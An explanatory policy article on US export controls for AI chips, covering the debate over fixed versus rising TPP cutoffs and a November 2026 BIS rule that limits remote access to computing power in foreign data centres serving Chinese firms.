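One argument for fixed cutoffs is that if a thousand A100s can help design a weapon, they can still do so after Nvidia releases something faster. Software also improves, so a chip of a given speed becomes more useful over time, as the work on training with RTX 4090s showed. That is arguably a reason to lower the cutoffs over time. Fixed cutoffs also suit the aim Jake Sullivan set in 2022 of keeping the largest possible lead, and companies planning products several years ahead know what the limits will be.

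The Trump administration disagreed. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release on the January rule that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". He argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. He presumably meant that Chinese developers who use American chips also write software for them, which makes it harder to switch to Huawei.

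Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that controls can preserve a lead for long. They point out that restrictions give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop alternatives, and that Chinese memory makers are quickly catching up. They cite Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution but failed to stop the technology from reaching Europe and the United States. They think investing in research is a better way to stay ahead.

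The comparison with textiles is loose. A mechanic who had worked with a spinning machine could build a copy abroad, but making a competitive AI chip takes a factory full of equipment that the US also restricts. Del Sozzo and colleagues themselves cite estimates that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2% in 2027. They call the H200 only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which is hard to reconcile with IFP's figure that the 910C reaches about 60% of the older H100's inference performance. But even if the two chips were equal, Huawei couldn't make enough of them, so foreign competition puts little pressure on the US yet to raise the cutoff for data-centre chips.

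The argument for raising the cutoffs is stronger for gaming cards. Fixed cutoffs restrict more of them with every generation, which does little for security because gaming cards are poor substitutes for data-centre chips in large training systems.

If the ceiling rose automatically, Chinese companies could plan on getting any American chip after a wait of a few years. To keep the same distance from the best chip, a ceiling of 21,000 would have to rise by 62% a year, to about 34,000 after one year and 55,000 after two, which is almost enough for the B300. The administration compromised by keeping the licence cutoffs fixed and letting officials raise the ceiling when they see fit. This gives the government more control than raising the 4800 cutoff to 21,000 would have, because it can still limit quantities and turn down individual buyers.

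### November 2026: a limit on rented computing

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could get around the chip controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export. The cutoffs in ECCN 3A090 therefore restricted where chips could be sent, but not who could use them remotely.

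*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November, now requires exporters to get a licence to send restricted chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides on applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

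The measure of "significant" is in TPP. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies above an aggregate TPP of 12 million, either in one data centre or across several that share work as a single system. Dividing by a chip's score gives the largest number of chips that a data centre can provide to such customers without a licence:

| Chip | TPP | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
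| H100 or H200 | 15,830 | 758 |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 573 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 214 |

The limit is small by the standards of AI development. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 have a combined TPP of 32.4 million, or 2.7 times the limit. A training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations takes about 90 days on 9,750 H100s and would take more than three years on 758.

The limit is stricter for newer chips than it looks. Because the B300's score comes from 4-bit arithmetic, 214 of them do 36% fewer 16-bit operations per second than 758 H200s. Because the limit is fixed, it will also allow fewer chips as each one gets faster.

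12 million is exactly 2,500 times 4800, and it also equals 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Either could be its origin, or it may simply be a round number. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have chosen it, since its press release said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

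Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Chinese companies may still be able to get around the rule by building data centres inside the United States and using them from abroad, which Nanos and his co-authors point out is legal.

The rule also extended the licence requirement for the chips themselves to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files regular reports, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia soon told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

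BIS also used the rule to formally abolish the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the government never enforced.

### The cutoffs in December 2026

The November rule appears to have left the numbers in ECCN 3A090 alone. BIS mentions no new TPP or density figure in its summary of the rule, and Morrison Foerster's list of the changes includes none. The firm does report a change to the control list, but it removes a separate entry for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The cutoffs that BIS published in October 2023 therefore still decide which chips need a licence, and the two numbers from 2026 apply alongside them:

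| Cutoff | What it decides |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4800, or TPP of 1600 with density of 5.92 | Whether a chip meets an upper line |
| TPP of 2400 with density of 1.6, or TPP of 1600 with density of 3.2 | Whether a chip meets a lower line |
| TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s | Whether BIS considers a licence for China case by case or presumes a refusal |
| Aggregate TPP of 12 million | Whether chips for a foreign data centre need a licence because of its Chinese customers |

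The government can still require a licence for a chip below all of these by sending its maker a letter, as it did with the H20. More changes may follow. The public can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Nanos and his co-authors wrote on 4 December that further legislation was on the way, naming the RASA and MATCH bills.
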